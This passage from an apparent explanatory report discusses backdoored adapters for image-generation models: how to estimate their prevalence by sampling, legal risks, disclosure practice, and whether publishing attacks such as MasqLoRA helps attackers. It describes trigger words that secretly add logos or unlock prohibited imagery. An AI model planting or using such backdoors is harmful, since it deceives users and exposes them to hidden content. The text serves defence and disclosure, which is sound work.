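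Laboratory tests can't show how common backdoors are among published adapters. To estimate that, researchers would have to download a random sample, screen the weights and examine every suspicious file by hand. A random sample is better than a list of files already under suspicion because it includes adapters nobody suspected.

If a perfect screening method found no backdoors in 3,000 randomly chosen adapters, the true share would probably be below 0.1 percent. On a site with 225,000 adapters, up to 225 could still be backdoored. If the method catches only half of all backdoors, these limits double to 0.2 percent and 450. Researchers would therefore have to plant known backdoors in the sample to measure how many their method misses.

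Choosing adapters in proportion to their downloads would instead show how often a person who downloads an adapter gets a backdoored one. That rate matters more to users, and measuring it could take less work because the same popular files would come up repeatedly. A survey of adapters would still miss backdoors in encoders and denoisers, and probably any split between two adapters.

Researchers can show that a phrase has a strong effect that the download page doesn't mention, but not that the publisher intended it. They would be safer publishing a count of undisclosed effects, and calling an effect a backdoor only when there is other evidence of intent.

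#### Legal questions

Researchers should get legal advice before downloading anything, because the law varies by country. A site's terms may forbid bulk downloads, and an adapter's licence may restrict its use. Some adapters generate images of real people who never agreed to be depicted.

The most serious problem is that a hidden function may produce pictures that are illegal to create or possess, even for research. Africa and colleagues examined only the weights, which avoids generating such pictures. Researchers whose survey involves generating pictures should agree in advance with the site and the authorities on what happens if illegal material appears.

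#### Whom to tell, and how much

Naming a publisher could harm an honest hobbyist who had merged in a stranger's adapter. Researchers could first tell the site privately and ask the publisher where the weights came from. But waiting leaves users exposed, so researchers should set a deadline for publishing the result. The vague replies that Chen and colleagues got from two sites suggest a private report may not be enough.

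What researchers should publish depends on the kind of backdoor. If an everyday word adds a company's logo, users need to know the word so that they can recognize affected pictures. If a secret word unlocks prohibited material, researchers should release the file's hash but withhold the word, because publishing it would let everyone who already has the file use the backdoor.

### Doesn't publishing attacks help attackers?

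Publishing an attack such as MasqLoRA can help attackers. Lyu and colleagues explain why plain poisoning fails and how to get around the problem, so someone who had tried poisoning and given up could now succeed.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their approach as "offense for the sake of defense". They obscured the sensitive pictures in their paper and say they aim to encourage safer systems and audits. They also announced that they would release their code, which would make the attack easier for both researchers and attackers to repeat.

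There are good reasons to publish anyway. Defenders need backdoored adapters to measure whether a detector works on them, and NDDL was tested on MasqLoRA in the same year that the attack appeared at a conference. Keeping MasqLoRA's method secret might not have delayed attackers for long, because its central idea, giving the trigger the meaning of something else, had been public since *Rickrolling the Artist* in 2022.

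These reasons are stronger for some material than for others. Defenders need to know an attack's objective, how often it works and what traces it leaves. They have much less need for a tool that anyone can run without understanding it, or for finished adapters with triggers that produce prohibited content. Africa and colleagues made a similar distinction when they withheld the details of how to evade their method.

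Attackers can use a published method immediately, but users are safer only after somebody builds a defence and the sharing sites adopt it. Researchers could shorten this delay by giving the sites both the attack and a working audit before releasing any code.

A hosted benchmark would let researchers test detectors on dangerous components without those components being distributed. The organizers would keep the altered files on their own computers, run the detectors that researchers submit, and return only the scores. Researchers couldn't tune a detector to the particular backdoors in the test, but they would also learn less from their failures, because they couldn't examine the components their detectors missed. The organizers could release older files once the sharing sites could recognize them.
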